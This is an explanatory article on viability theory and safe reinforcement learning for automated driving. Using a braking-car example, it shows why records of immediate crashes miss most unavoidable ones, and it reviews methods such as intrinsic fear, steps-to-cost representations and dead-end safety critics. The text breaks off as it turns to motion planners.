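# Learning which driving states and actions make a crash unavoidable

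## Why a record of immediate violations misses most unavoidable crashes

A moving system is in an unviable state when it has not yet failed but no available action can prevent failure. A car that approaches a stationary lorry too fast to stop is in an unviable state for a second or two before it hits the lorry. The term belongs to viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin pioneered for systems that persist without ever settling at an equilibrium. *Viability in State-Action Space* (Heim, 2019), a doctoral thesis on legged robots, lists evolution, economics and politics among the subjects that motivated the theory. The theory also suits driving, because a car in traffic has no equilibrium to settle at and its driver's first task is to stay out of a certain set of states for the whole journey.

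The theory has become useful to builders of robots and automated cars because so much control software is now learned. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, in a simulator or on a real machine, and adjusts its behaviour based on the results. Crashes are an obvious thing to learn from, and the easiest way to record them is to store each state, the action the program took there, and whether the next state was a crash. In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) give their learning algorithm this kind of feedback, the new state and a true-or-false value for failure.

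Every flag in a record of immediate violations is correct, but at ordinary driving speeds the flags mark moments when the crash was already certain. The record doesn't flag the action that made the crash certain, which often came more than a second earlier.

### A car, an obstacle and ten decisions a second

A car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) straight towards a stopped obstacle. It can brake at up to 8 m/s² but cannot steer, and its controller chooses a new braking level every 0.1 s. The car's state consists of its speed and its gap to the obstacle. Under full braking from 20 m/s, it stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m, which takes 2.5 s, or 25 decisions.

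The *failure set* consists of the states that are violations in themselves. Here those are the states with a gap of zero. On a real road they would also include leaving the carriageway, and the designer can add others. A state is *viable* if some sequence of actions keeps the car out of the failure set forever or, in a weaker version, up to a stated horizon. At 20 m/s every gap above 25 m is viable, because the car can stop before reaching the obstacle and stay there. (At exactly 25 m it stops with its bumper against the obstacle, which counts as contact.) The viable states form the *viability kernel*. Any state outside the kernel is *unviable*, meaning that the car has already failed or can no longer avoid failure.

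Controllers choose actions, so the definitions must also cover *state-action pairs*, each consisting of a state and an action taken in it. The *viable set* contains the pairs whose next state is viable, and the *unviable set* contains the rest. Every action from an unviable state belongs to the unviable set, because a state with even one action leading to a viable state would itself be viable. The other pairs in the unviable set are *critical pairs*, in which a mistaken action leads from a viable state to an unviable one.

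The car has a critical pair at a gap of 26.5 m. Full braking from there stops it 1.5 m short of the obstacle. If the controller coasts for one step instead, the car covers 2 m and arrives at 24.5 m, still at 20 m/s. Even under full braking from then on, it reaches the obstacle at √(400 − 16 × 24.5) = √8, or about 2.8 m/s. The crash is now certain, although contact is 1.2 s away if the car keeps coasting and more than 2 s away if it brakes. Any braking softer than about 2 m/s² during that one step also makes the crash unavoidable, so the critical actions at 26.5 m range from 0 to about 2 m/s², and the viable ones from there up to 8 m/s².

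### Where the flags fall

An *immediate violation* is a state-action pair whose next state lies in the failure set. In one step at 20 m/s, the car covers 2 m if it coasts and 1.96 m if it brakes fully. A record of immediate violations therefore marks only pairs in roughly the last 2 m before the obstacle.

| Gap at 20 m/s | Full braking from here | Does the record mark coasting here? | Status of the state |
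|---|---|---|---|
| 26.5 m | stops 1.5 m short | no | viable |
| 24.5 m | hits at 2.8 m/s | no | unviable |
| 16 m | hits at 12 m/s | no | unviable |
| 9 m | hits at 16 m/s | no | unviable |
| 2.1 m | hits at 19.1 m/s | no | unviable |
| 1.9 m | hits at 19.2 m/s | yes | unviable |

A controller that avoids only the pairs marked in this record would brake too late to prevent the crash. Even if it braked 2.1 m from the obstacle, slightly earlier than the record requires, the car would slow by less than 1 m/s and hit the obstacle at about 19 m/s.

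The strip of unviable gaps at 20 m/s is 25 m deep and the record covers 2 m of it, which is 8 per cent. For a speed $v$, a maximum deceleration $b$ and a decision interval $\Delta t$, the covered share is

$$\frac{v\,\Delta t}{v^2/(2b)}=\frac{2b\,\Delta t}{v}.$$

The share of the strip that the record covers shrinks as the car goes faster (about 5 per cent at 30 m/s) and as decisions come closer together. If a controller decides a hundred times a second and logs each decision, its record covers 0.8 per cent of the strip, so finer logging makes the problem worse.

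The 8 per cent figure overstates how useful the record is, because at 20 m/s the record contains no critical pairs. It marks only states that the car reaches after travelling through 23 m of unviable ones. A car that coasts from a gap of 26.5 m into the obstacle makes fourteen decisions, at gaps of 26.5 m, 24.5 m and so on down to 0.5 m. The first decision is the mistake, but the record flags only the fourteenth. The twelve in between affect how hard the car hits, but not whether it crashes. The mistake and the flag can coincide only below 1.6 m/s in this example. At 1 m/s with 8 cm to go, a car that coasts will hit the obstacle within one step, whereas braking would stop it in just over 6 cm.

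Widening the failure set to count any close approach as a violation does not work well, because the right margin depends on speed. The car needs about 6 m to stop from 10 m/s, 25 m from 20 m/s and 56 m from 30 m/s. A fixed margin of 25 m would prevent the car from parking behind another one and would still let it crash on a motorway. A threshold on the time left before contact has the same problem, because the point of no return for a coasting car comes 0.6 s before contact at 10 m/s and 1.9 s before at 30 m/s.

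For some systems, a record of immediate violations is nearly good enough. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, studied two simplified models of a running leg, a point mass on a spring, in which the controller picks the landing angle once per stride, at the top of each flight phase. They tabulated the outcomes of 800 by 800 combinations of state and angle and found that, apart from unusual corner cases, the viable set was equal or almost equal to the set of pairs that do not fail immediately. Because one decision covers a whole stride, a runner that survives the next step is rarely bound to fall later. The car, by contrast, takes 25 decisions to stop. How much the record misses depends on how many decisions fit between the last one that could prevent the crash and the crash itself, and for a car at speed that number is large.

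### The same definitions in symbols

Write $s$ for a state, $a$ for an action and $T(s,a)$ for the state one step later, assuming for now that the same action in the same state always has the same result. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to each state. With $S_F$ for the failure set, the viability kernel is

$$S_V=\{\,s:\ \exists\,\pi\ \ \forall t\ge 0,\ \ s_t\notin S_F\,\},\qquad s_0=s,\quad s_{t+1}=T(s_t,\pi(s_t)).$$

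*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition in slightly different notation. The order of the two quantifiers matters because the same policy must work at every future time. For the car, the kernel consists of the gaps and speeds with $d>v^2/16$.

Heim and von Rohr's paper equivalently defines the kernel, without referring to trajectories, as the largest set of unfailed states in which every state has at least one action that leads back into the set. A car at 26.5 m can brake into another viable state, from which it can brake into another, and so on.

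For pairs, the definitions read

$$Q_F=\{(s,a): T(s,a)\in S_F\},\qquad Q_V=\{(s,a): T(s,a)\in S_V\},$$

$$Q_{\mathrm{crit}}=\{(s,a): s\in S_V,\ T(s,a)\notin S_V\}.$$

$Q_F$ is the set of immediate violations, $Q_V$ is the viable set, and $Q_{\mathrm{crit}}$ is the set of critical pairs. The unviable set $Q_U$ is everything outside $Q_V$. It always contains $Q_F$, and a record of immediate violations misses the rest of $Q_U$.

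In practice, $Q_V$ is more useful than the kernel alone because it reduces safety over an unlimited future to a check on the present state and action. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) point out in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that choosing only pairs from $Q_V$ is both necessary and sufficient for a policy to be safe from every viable state. It is necessary because any other pair leads out of the kernel and eventually to failure. It is sufficient because a pair in $Q_V$ leads to a viable state, and every viable state offers another pair in $Q_V$. A *safety filter* applies this check to each action the main controller proposes. If the pair is unviable, the filter replaces the action, typically by handing control to a *fallback policy* such as full braking. A filter that has the exact set needs no prediction while the car is moving.

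Other papers use different names for these objects, and sometimes use one name for different sets. Roboticists call a vehicle's unviable states *inevitable collision states*. *Safe Value Functions* calls the set of these states the unviability kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines a "critical set" that matches the critical pairs above exactly, but Massiani, Heim and Trimpe use that name for a smaller set. They start from a nominal policy, the controller one would run if safety were no concern, and include only the unviable actions that are at least as close to the nominal action as the nearest viable action is. If the nominal policy coasts at 26.5 m, the nearest viable action is braking at about 2 m/s², and their set includes every action that brakes less than that. If the nominal policy already brakes at 5 m/s² there, their set includes no actions at that state, because a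 filter would have nothing to correct.

Reachability theory, a neighbouring branch of control theory, describes the unviable states as a *backward reachable set* of the failure set, meaning the states from which the system eventually fails whatever the controller does. The same phrase can also mean nearly the opposite. Heim's thesis uses it for the states from which some choice of actions steers the system into a desirable target. *Towards safe and optimal flight* (2026), on drones with several rotors, approximates the viability kernel as the infinite-horizon backward reachable set of a safe set. The meaning depends on what the target is and whether the controller is trying to reach it or avoid it.

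Even when the target is desirable, its backward reachable set may be smaller than the kernel. The two sets coincide for the braking car if the target is "at rest short of the obstacle". But if the target is a destination on the far side of the obstacle, no state on this side can reach it, even though a car parked 10 m short of the obstacle is in no danger. Heim and von Rohr's paper has a similar example of a walking robot that can stay on its feet even though its route to a location is blocked.

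### Marking backwards from the crash

The complete set of unviable state-action pairs can be built from the incomplete record. The procedure starts by marking every pair that fails immediately. It then marks every state whose actions are all marked, since the controller fails there whatever it does. Next, it marks every pair that leads into a marked state. It repeats these last two steps until a full round adds no new marks. The marked pairs are then the unviable set, and the unmarked states are the viability kernel.

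Heim and Spröwitz start instead with all the state-action pairs that do not cause immediate failure. They delete the pairs that lead to a state with no remaining pairs, update the list of states that still have at least one, and repeat until the list stops changing.

Heim and von Rohr's paper gives a toy example small enough to work through by hand. A spaceship hovers above the ground at one of four heights, numbered 1 to 4 from the top, and state 5 is the crash. Gravity grows stronger near the ground. At each height the ship can fire its thrusters at either of two levels or fall, which makes twelve state-action pairs.

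In state 4, gravity pulls the ship down to state 5 whichever of the three actions it takes. The first round therefore marks all three state-action pairs, along with any other pair that leads directly to state 5. State 4 now has no unmarked action, so it is marked too, although a ship at that height has not yet crashed. The next round marks every pair that leads to state 4.

At state 3, the ship can avoid failure only by staying where it is. The other two actions take it down to state 4 or 5, so both are now marked. State 3 remains in the kernel because staying is unmarked, and states 1 and 2 remain because each also has at least one unmarked action. Another round adds no marks, so the procedure ends with the kernel {1, 2, 3}.

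The two losing actions at state 3 are critical pairs. A record of immediate violations would miss any of the twelve pairs that leads to 4 rather than 5. State 3 also shows that viability is a weak guarantee. A ship there can hover forever, but only if it chooses the one right action every time, and it can never climb back to 2.

In their simulations, the same researchers replaced the four heights with a continuous scale from 0 to 2, with the ground at 2, and limited the ship's thrust to 0.5. Full thrust balances gravity at about 0.56. Between that point and the ground, about 72 per cent of the range, the ship has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. The researchers tuned the gravity to make this unviable region large, so the figure is no guide to real vehicles, but it fairly illustrates what a learning algorithm may face.

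The braking car follows the same pattern as the spaceship, but over more rounds. In $n$ steps of full braking from 20 m/s it covers $2n-0.04n^2$ metres, and the marked states reach that far out after $n$ rounds: 1.96 m after one round, 3.84 m after two, 9 m after five, 16 m after ten and 25 m after twenty-five, where they stop. The state at 24.5 m is marked in round 22, and the coasting pair at 26.5 m is marked immediately afterwards. The round in which a state is marked is the number of steps for which the best possible driver could put off the crash, counting the step in which it happens.

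Heim and von Rohr use the same ordering to prove convergence for finite systems. They sort the unviable states by the longest possible run from each state to failure. Every action from a state with one step left fails immediately, so a learner that tries those actions observes the failures directly. It can then use the values it learned there to update states with two steps left, then three, and so on. No run through the unviable states can visit the same state twice, because repeating that loop would avoid failure forever, so with finitely many states the process has to end.

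The procedure requires knowing where every action leads, including actions that nobody took. With the log of the car that coasted into the obstacle, it can mark coasting at 0.5 m but not the state itself, because the log contains no attempt to brake there. The marking therefore stops after a single state-action pair. The log lacks *coverage*, the share of the relevant state-action space that the data contain.

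Treating the unexamined pairs as viable will produce some *false-safe errors*, which are unviable pairs labeled viable, and a safety filter will let them through. If the unexamined pairs are instead treated as unviable, and the remaining labels are correct, the result is an *inner approximation* of the viable set, which contains only viable pairs but may leave out many others.

A model of the dynamics can, in principle, identify the unavoidable crashes that a record of immediate violations misses, but the results depend on the model's accuracy. Position and speed are continuous, so computing these cases in practice requires either a grid of representative states or a function that generalises from examples. One such function is a *safety value function*, whose sign shows whether failure is still avoidable.

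### What one simulated run can prove

Labels take less computation to get from a *rollout*, which is one simulated run from a chosen starting state under a chosen policy. To label a state-action pair, the simulator takes the action first and then follows the policy. Under the definition of the kernel, a run in which the car survives is enough to label the pair viable, because it shows that *at least one* policy avoids failure. A crash is not enough to label the pair unviable, because *every* policy would have to fail after that action and the run tested only one.

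The car that coasted from 26.5 m crashed even though its starting state was viable. The crash showed only that coasting from that state would lead to a crash. To show that a state is unviable, one has to rule out every possible sequence of actions, and with just three braking levels, 25 decisions allow about 850 billion sequences. The backward procedure avoids checking them all because it classifies each state once and reuses the answer for every run that passes through it.

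If a car can only brake, a single run with full braking is enough to show whether a crash is unavoidable. There is no need to search over other action sequences, because none of them covers less ground in a given time. This no longer holds if the car can also steer. A car modelled very roughly as a point that can accelerate sideways as hard as it can brake would move 2 m to the side in about 0.7 s, while travelling 14 m forward at 20 m/s. With a free lane beside the obstacle, many of the gaps between 14 m and 25 m would then be viable at that speed, but rollouts that only ever brake would wrongly label all of them unviable. An unviable label based on a crashed rollout is therefore only as reliable as the policy used in that rollout.

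Survival is better evidence, but one limit is the simulation's horizon, because a run proves viability only up to the time it ends. Suppose a car starts 24.5 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s and brakes fully, and the simulation ends after 2 s. The car is then half a metre short of the obstacle and still moving at 4 m/s. A script that checks only for contact will label the starting state viable, even though the car would hit the obstacle about 0.15 s later.

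Ending each run in a state known to be viable solves this problem. If the car is stopped in front of a stationary obstacle when the run ends, it can stay there indefinitely, so the finite run proves viability for all time. Controllers that plan over a short horizon while driving have the same problem, and Massiani and colleagues note in *Safe Value Functions* that the constraint on the final state is important to these controllers' guarantees.

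The simulator must also be accurate. Suppose that the real car brakes at 7 m/s² on a damp road instead of 8. It now needs 28.6 m to stop, and from 26.5 m, where the simulated car stopped with 1.5 m to spare, it hits the obstacle at more than 5 m/s. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a safety filter entirely on runs inside a learned model of the dynamics. They state that safety carries over to the real environment only as far as the model matches it. They therefore make the filter avoid regions where the model's predictions are uncertain, as well as failures. This would not protect against a model that overestimates the brakes without showing any uncertainty in its predictions.

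Randomness weakens the evidence further, because a run may avoid a crash by luck if wind, road surface or sensor noise can change the outcome. Eisele and colleagues therefore call a state viable if some policy avoids failure for $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. They make no claim about an infinite horizon, since unbounded noise will eventually cause a failure. One run is very weak evidence about this probability. Supporting a failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 independent runs from the same starting state without a crash.

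These weaknesses bias the labels in different directions. When a weak policy crashes from a viable state, the label is too pessimistic, and a filter built on it will brake earlier than necessary. When a run ends too soon or the simulated brakes are too good, the label is a false-safe error, meaning that it marks an unsafe state as safe, and the filter will intervene too late. Better policies correct only the pessimistic labels, so fixing false-safe errors requires continuing each run until the outcome is clear and using a simulator that does not overstate the car's braking ability.

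## Predicting a crash within a fixed number of steps

The simplest way to extend a record of immediate violations is to mark the states before each crash as well. When a run ends in a crash, the program labels the last $k$ states dangerous and all earlier ones safe. The designer chooses $k$ in advance. A classifier trained on these labels then estimates whether a new state lies within $k$ steps of a crash. The method needs a way to recognise a crash once it has happened, but it doesn't need a model of the car or a search over actions.

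### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2016) uses a version of this idea to try to stop deep Q-networks from forgetting about crashes. These neural networks estimate the total future reward of each available action, and they usually train on a store of recent experience. Once a network has learned to avoid crashes, crashes drop out of the store, its estimates drift, and it starts crashing again. A heavier penalty for crashing doesn't solve this, because the penalized examples still drop out.

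Their remedy keeps the states before each catastrophe in a separate danger buffer, and puts earlier states in a safe buffer. A second network, the fear model $F$, trains on batches drawn half from each buffer and outputs a number between 0 and 1. When an action earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the Q-network's training target becomes

$$r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s'),$$

where the "fear factor" $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty now arrives up to $k$ steps before the crash.

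$F$ overestimates the chance of a crash when danger states are rare in the agent's experience, because they make up half of every batch. Suppose 1 per cent of all visited states belong in the danger buffer, and 5 per cent of the visits to one state ended in a crash within the window. A perfectly trained fear model would output about 0.84 for that state.

The first test was a toy problem in which a player on a hill gets more reward the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary Q-network soon learned to stay on the hill, but then began always walking uphill and over the edge. With a window of five steps and $\lambda=40$, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

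In Cart-Pole, where the program balances a pole on a moving cart, a short window worked on some runs and failed on others. On the bad runs, the fear model's output rose above zero only in the five moves before each catastrophe, when it was too late to correct course. Lipton and colleagues settled on a window of 20. Across their experiments, they noticed that when the window is too small, the fear signal appears only once a catastrophe is inevitable and seems not to help.

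The experiments also included three Atari games, with a five-step window and each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fearful network scored higher and died less often than the ordinary one. In Seaquest, it scored higher but died about as often. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road through traffic, the ordinary network scored no points in a few thousand episodes, while the fearful one improved quickly.

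If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states, training with an accurate fear model is guaranteed to lose no more than $\lambda\varepsilon$ in average reward. But a danger state here is any state from which *some* short sequence of moves reaches a catastrophe. A car overtaking a lorry is in a danger state for the whole manoeuvre, since one swerve would cause a crash within a second. A good driver in traffic is in danger states most of the time, and at $\lambda=40$ the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 2.5 per cent.

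### Why one window does not fit all speeds

A window of $k$ steps is a threshold on the time left before contact, so no single $k$ works for the braking car at every speed. The table assumes that the car coasts into the obstacle at constant speed and, as before, makes ten decisions a second.

| Speed | Gaps from which no braking avoids contact | Marked by a window of 5 | Marked by a window of 20 |
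|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | up to 6 m | last 5 m | last 20 m |
| 20 m/s | up to 25 m | last 10 m | last 40 m |
| 30 m/s | up to 56 m | last 15 m | last 60 m |

At all three speeds, the five-step window marks only states in which a crash is already unavoidable. The twenty-step window extends back past the point where a crash becomes unavoidable, so it also marks states in which the car can still avoid one. At 10 m/s, these make up more than two thirds of the strip it marks.

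The right window also depends on what the driver does after the mistake. A window of 14 steps is just long enough to include the coasting car's mistake at a gap of 26.5 m. If another driver reaches a gap of 24.5 m at 20 m/s and brakes fully from there, the crash is equally certain but takes 22 steps to happen. The same window therefore puts the first eight states of this run in the safe buffer, and all eight are false-safe errors. Harder braking produces more of these errors because it delays the crash.

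### Predicting how many steps remain

A yes-or-no label is the same for a state one step before a crash and a state nineteen steps before it. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) instead train a "steps-to-cost" network, which outputs a probability for each possible number of steps until the next violation, up to a fixed horizon. They argue that a single risk score cannot express both the immediate danger and the danger further ahead. Their method, SRPL, gives the policy this distribution as input along with the state. It subtracts nothing from the reward, so the policy can learn when being close to danger matters.

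Their motivating experiment used a small island on a grid, with water cells that end the run. An agent with an ordinary Q-network fell in early on, then rated every cell as bad and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start. When the agent also received the true distance to the nearest water as input, it explored more and learned to reach the goal. That distance is fixed by the island's layout, whereas the steps-to-cost network has to learn its estimates from what the agent happened to do.

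Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, applied the method to recorded traffic. They drew 5,000 training scenarios and 1,000 test scenarios from each of two datasets, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the Boston part of nuPlan. The MetaDrive simulator replayed these scenarios with background vehicles that react to the learning car. The policy receives a simulated lidar scan with a range of 50 m, the distances to the road's edges, the car's own motion and ten waypoints along its route, and it outputs steering and acceleration.

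After each scenario, the program labels the states by walking backwards through the log. A step with a collision or an excursion off the road gets 0, the step before it gets 1, and so on up to a horizon of 60. Pairs of neighbouring numbers share a bin, which makes 30 bins. The last bin contains everything from 58 steps upwards, including states after which the log shows no violation at all. If $S_\nu(y\mid s)$ is the probability that the network assigns to bin $y$ in state $s$, training minimises the average of

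$$-\log S_\nu(y\mid s)$$

over the labelled states. The policy then chooses its action from the state joined to the 30 probabilities.

At ten decisions a second, 60 steps would cover six seconds. Once a crash is unavoidable for the example car at 30 m/s, full braking can delay it by at most 38 steps, so this horizon largely solves the problem of the window being too short. It still doesn't identify when a crash becomes unavoidable. A crash predicted in twelve steps may be avoidable at one speed and certain at another, and the policy has to infer which from the rest of its input. Sometimes it can't. At 30 m/s the example car needs 56 m to stop, so by the time a stationary obstacle comes within lidar range, braking can no longer prevent the crash.

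Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained five reinforcement learning algorithms with and without the extra input. All five are designed to maximise reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit, and they differ in how they enforce the limit. Success means reaching the destination. The cost is 2 points for each step with a collision and 2 for each step off the road, averaged over scenarios. Each cell below gives the result without SRPL, then with it.

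| Algorithm | Success, Waymo | Cost, Waymo | Success, nuPlan | Cost, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 88% → 82% | 2.00 → 1.52 | 79% → 78% | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81% → 90% | 2.03 → 1.54 | 72% → 66% | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 67% → 92% | 1.15 → 1.22 | 52% → 71% | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 82% → 83% | 2.61 → 1.60 | 92% → 74% | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 89% → 93% | 1.96 → 1.25 | 78% → 85% | 3.24 → 2.75 |

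Success rose in six of the ten comparisons and cost fell in seven, but both improved in only four. P3O was the only algorithm to improve on both measures in both datasets. On nuPlan, TRPO-PID reached its destination more often but its cost doubled, and OnCRPO got worse on both measures. Replaying the recorded human driving gave costs of 0.16 and 0.07, so even the best learned drivers committed far more violations than the human drivers.

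A lower average cost doesn't necessarily mean fewer failed journeys. With PPO-Lagrangian on nuPlan, SRPL cut the average cost by about a quarter, yet the share of scenarios in which the car left the road rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The cost counts every violating step, so a few long violations can dominate the average. The significance tests compare the agents scenario by scenario, without correcting for multiple comparisons. They are good evidence about these trained agents but weaker evidence about new training runs, since each algorithm had only four random seeds.

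When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on the other, SRPL raised success in five of ten comparisons and lowered cost in six. SRPL helped most clearly against sensor noise. As random noise in the lidar readings increased, the cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10, while the cost of CPO with SRPL stayed below 3 at every noise level tested. The researchers tried only Gaussian noise, which poorly approximates the effects of rain or fog.

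### One driver's crash and every driver's crash

Both methods learn from what the driver did after each state. Early in training the driver is bad, and a single crashed run cannot show that a state is unviable, so the labels will mark many states in which a competent driver would avoid a crash by braking. Mani and colleagues hoped to weaken this dependence on the driver by learning from the agent's entire experience, since driving in the wrong lane, for example, is dangerous whoever is driving. But with on-policy algorithms, which update the policy from its own latest runs, they discard samples from older policies to keep the data relevant to the current one. All five algorithms in the driving study are on-policy, although Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe their buffer as drawing on the entire history. A longer history would average over more of the drivers produced during training, but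 these may not include the best possible driver.

In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built a monitor that watches a trained agent and warns when a safety violation is likely. For highway driving, they ran one agent for 4,000 episodes, of which 222 ended in a collision, and labelled each episode as a whole safe or unsafe. A monitor trained on one agent's driving is useful for warning a human to take over from that agent, but it cannot predict whether the human will still have time to avoid the crash. Its labels also go out of date when someone retrains the agent.

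Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set out the difference formally in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*. Their example is a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous and never learns to drive on them. With an expert ready to take the wheel, the beginner could keep practising until just before even the expert could no longer prevent a crash. They define dead ends as the unviable states in which failure has not yet happened.

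Their method uses a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the future cost of a state-action pair. Let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if the action leads straight to failure, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, the critic for a given policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=c(s,a)+(1-c(s,a))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q^\pi(s',a').$$

The critic for the best possible recovery policy satisfies

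$$Q^*(s,a)=c(s,a)+(1-c(s,a))\,\gamma\,\min_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

The two equations differ only in the next action. The first critic's value is for a driver who carries on as usual, and the second's is for a driver who does whatever is safest from then on. If actions have deterministic outcomes, a crash after $n$ further steps gives a value of $\gamma^n$ and no crash gives 0.

The car is again at 26.5 m and 20 m/s, with $\gamma=0.99$ and a usual policy that always coasts. If it coasts now, it crashes on the fourteenth step, so $Q^\pi=0.99^{13}\approx0.88$. If it brakes fully for one step and then coasts, it also crashes on the fourteenth step. The critic for the coasting policy therefore gives the same value to braking, which could save the car, as to coasting, which makes the crash unavoidable. The critic for the best recovery gives braking a value of 0. It gives coasting a value of $0.99^{22}\approx0.80$,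 because after one step of coasting even full braking only delays the crash.

Recovery RL, an earlier method, uses the first kind of critic. It blocks any action whose value exceeds a threshold and switches to a recovery policy that picks the action with the lowest value. In this example, the critic's values would not lead the recovery policy to favor braking. Zhang and colleagues instead train the critic on the recovery policy. Since $Q^*$ is never larger than $Q^\pi$, any policy that passes the old filter also passes the new one at the same threshold, so the task policy can explore at least as much.

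They also prove that a threshold can separate viable from unviable state-action pairs exactly if outcomes are certain and no run through the dead ends lasts longer than $H$ steps. Under these conditions, $Q^*$ is 0 for every viable pair and at least $\gamma^H$ for every unviable one, so a filter that allows only values below $\gamma^H$ keeps the car out of dead ends. For the example car at up to 20 m/s, $H$ is 25 and the threshold is about 0.78, just low enough to block coasting at 26.5 m. No such threshold works in general for $Q^\pi$, because it can be large even in viable states.

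On a real road, outcomes are uncertain, and a viable state may still carry some risk under the best driving. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) make a version of the argument that allows for this in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, which uses hospital records. They define a dead end as a patient state from which death follows whatever treatments come later. They prove that, with no discounting and a reward of −1 for death, the negative of a treatment's optimal value is the *minimum* probability of death after giving it. A state is a dead end exactly when that minimum is 1 for every available treatment. They note that supervised learning from observed outcomes lacks this property because it estimates how often patients died under the treatments they actually received.

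These results apply to the exact $Q^*$, which a learned critic may be far from. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs before the task began, on two million recorded transitions, half from an ordinary learning agent and half from random actions. They added the random half because the learning agent's failures tended to look alike. If the data don't include the manoeuvre that would have avoided the crash, the critic may wrongly rate the state as a dead end. It may also rate an untried action as safe when it isn't, and errors of this kind build up as the critic combines pieces of different runs. To limit them, the researchers avoid using the critic's estimates for actions missing from the data when they compute its training targets.

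They tested the method on five simulated navigation tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. In the task with a car-like robot, Recovery RL earned an average reward of 1.8 and entered an unsafe area in 4.3 per cent of test episodes. The new method earned 15.4 and entered one in 9.1 per cent, while an agent that ignored safety earned 16.7 and entered one in 73 per cent. The new method had a lower violation rate than Recovery RL in three of the five tasks and a higher one in the other two. Under the proof's assumptions there should be no violations, so either those assumptions didn't hold or the learned critic wasn't accurate enough.

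A second comparison better isolates the effect of the critic. The researchers took the agent that had ignored safety and attached each pretrained filter to it without further training. On the car task, Recovery RL overrode 61 per cent of the agent's actions, and the agent earned almost no reward (0.09). The filter based on the recovery policy overrode 33 per cent, and the agent earned 8.2. Violations were about equally rare, at 3.4 per cent with Recovery RL and 2.8 per cent with the other filter.

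### How many simulated crashes were avoidable

Labelling the steps before a crash as dangerous would do little harm if most crashes in a simulator were unavoidable from early on. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) provides some evidence on whether they are. It uses two language models to design traffic scenarios to make an automated car crash. One writes the scenarios, which place two other vehicles around the car, and the other gives new instructions when progress stalls. About 91 per cent of the scenarios ended in a collision. The researchers also labelled each collision as avoidable or unavoidable, because an unavoidable crash reveals little about a controller's weaknesses.

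Their rule looks at sampled moments in the last two seconds before contact. It counts the collision as avoidable if, at any of these moments, the car had at least 5 m of free space to one side, or the clear distance ahead exceeded

$$\frac{v^2}{2\times 6.5}+1.5\ \text{metres},$$

which is the stopping distance at a deceleration of 6.5 m/s² plus a margin.

With the simulator's built-in driver at the 60 mph speed limit, the rule labelled 39.8 per cent of the collisions avoidable. The share rose to 80.3 per cent when the researchers cut the driver's target speed by 20 per cent, and was 84.1 per cent with a learned controller at the original speed. Taken at face value, the 80.3 per cent figure means that a two-second danger window would have included at least one escapable state in four out of five crashes.

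The rule is too rough to establish whether a crash was avoidable, and it can err in both directions. Ghazal and colleagues chose its parameters themselves and call it a heuristic proxy that cannot replace reachability analysis. It doesn't check whether the car could reach the free space in time, so it counts a crash as avoidable if there is 5 m of empty road a tenth of a second before impact. It would also count a car struck from the side on a clear road as able to avoid the crash by braking.

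At high speed, the two-second limit can instead make the rule classify an avoidable crash as unavoidable. A car driving at a steady 60 mph towards a stationary obstacle is 54 m away two seconds before contact, but under the rule it needs 57 m to stop. Unless there is space at the side, the rule classifies the crash as unavoidable, even if the obstacle had been in plain view for half a minute. At 48 mph, the reduced target speed, the car is 43 m away and needs 37 m, so the crash counts as avoidable. This may explain part of the jump in the avoidable share from 40 to 80 per cent, but probably not all of it, because the other vehicles were usually moving. For scenarios from PAFOT, an older search method run for comparison, the avoidable share was 31 per cent at both speeds.

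## A classifier trained on a motion planner's dead ends

Searching through the actions a car could have taken gives better evidence that a crash was avoidable than a rule about its last two seconds. Motion planners are programs that do this kind of search routinely. They look for a sequence of actions that takes a vehicle from a start to a goal without a collision, and along the way they reach many states from which every continuation fails. *Faster Motion Planning Using Learned Local Viability Models* (Kalisiak and van de Panne, 2007) describes an early learned model of viability for simulated vehicles. Kalisiak's doctoral thesis, *Toward More Efficient Motion Planning with Differential Constraints* (2008), gives fuller results and adds a system that overrides a human driver.

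### Searching branches that are already lost

The planners in these experiments grow rapidly-exploring random trees (RRTs), which are trees of simulated motions that start at the vehicle's initial state. In each round, the planner picks a random target, finds the tree node nearest to it, and simulates a short motion from that node towards the target. It discards any motion that hits an obstacle. Most versions grow a second tree backwards from the goal and finish when the two trees meet.

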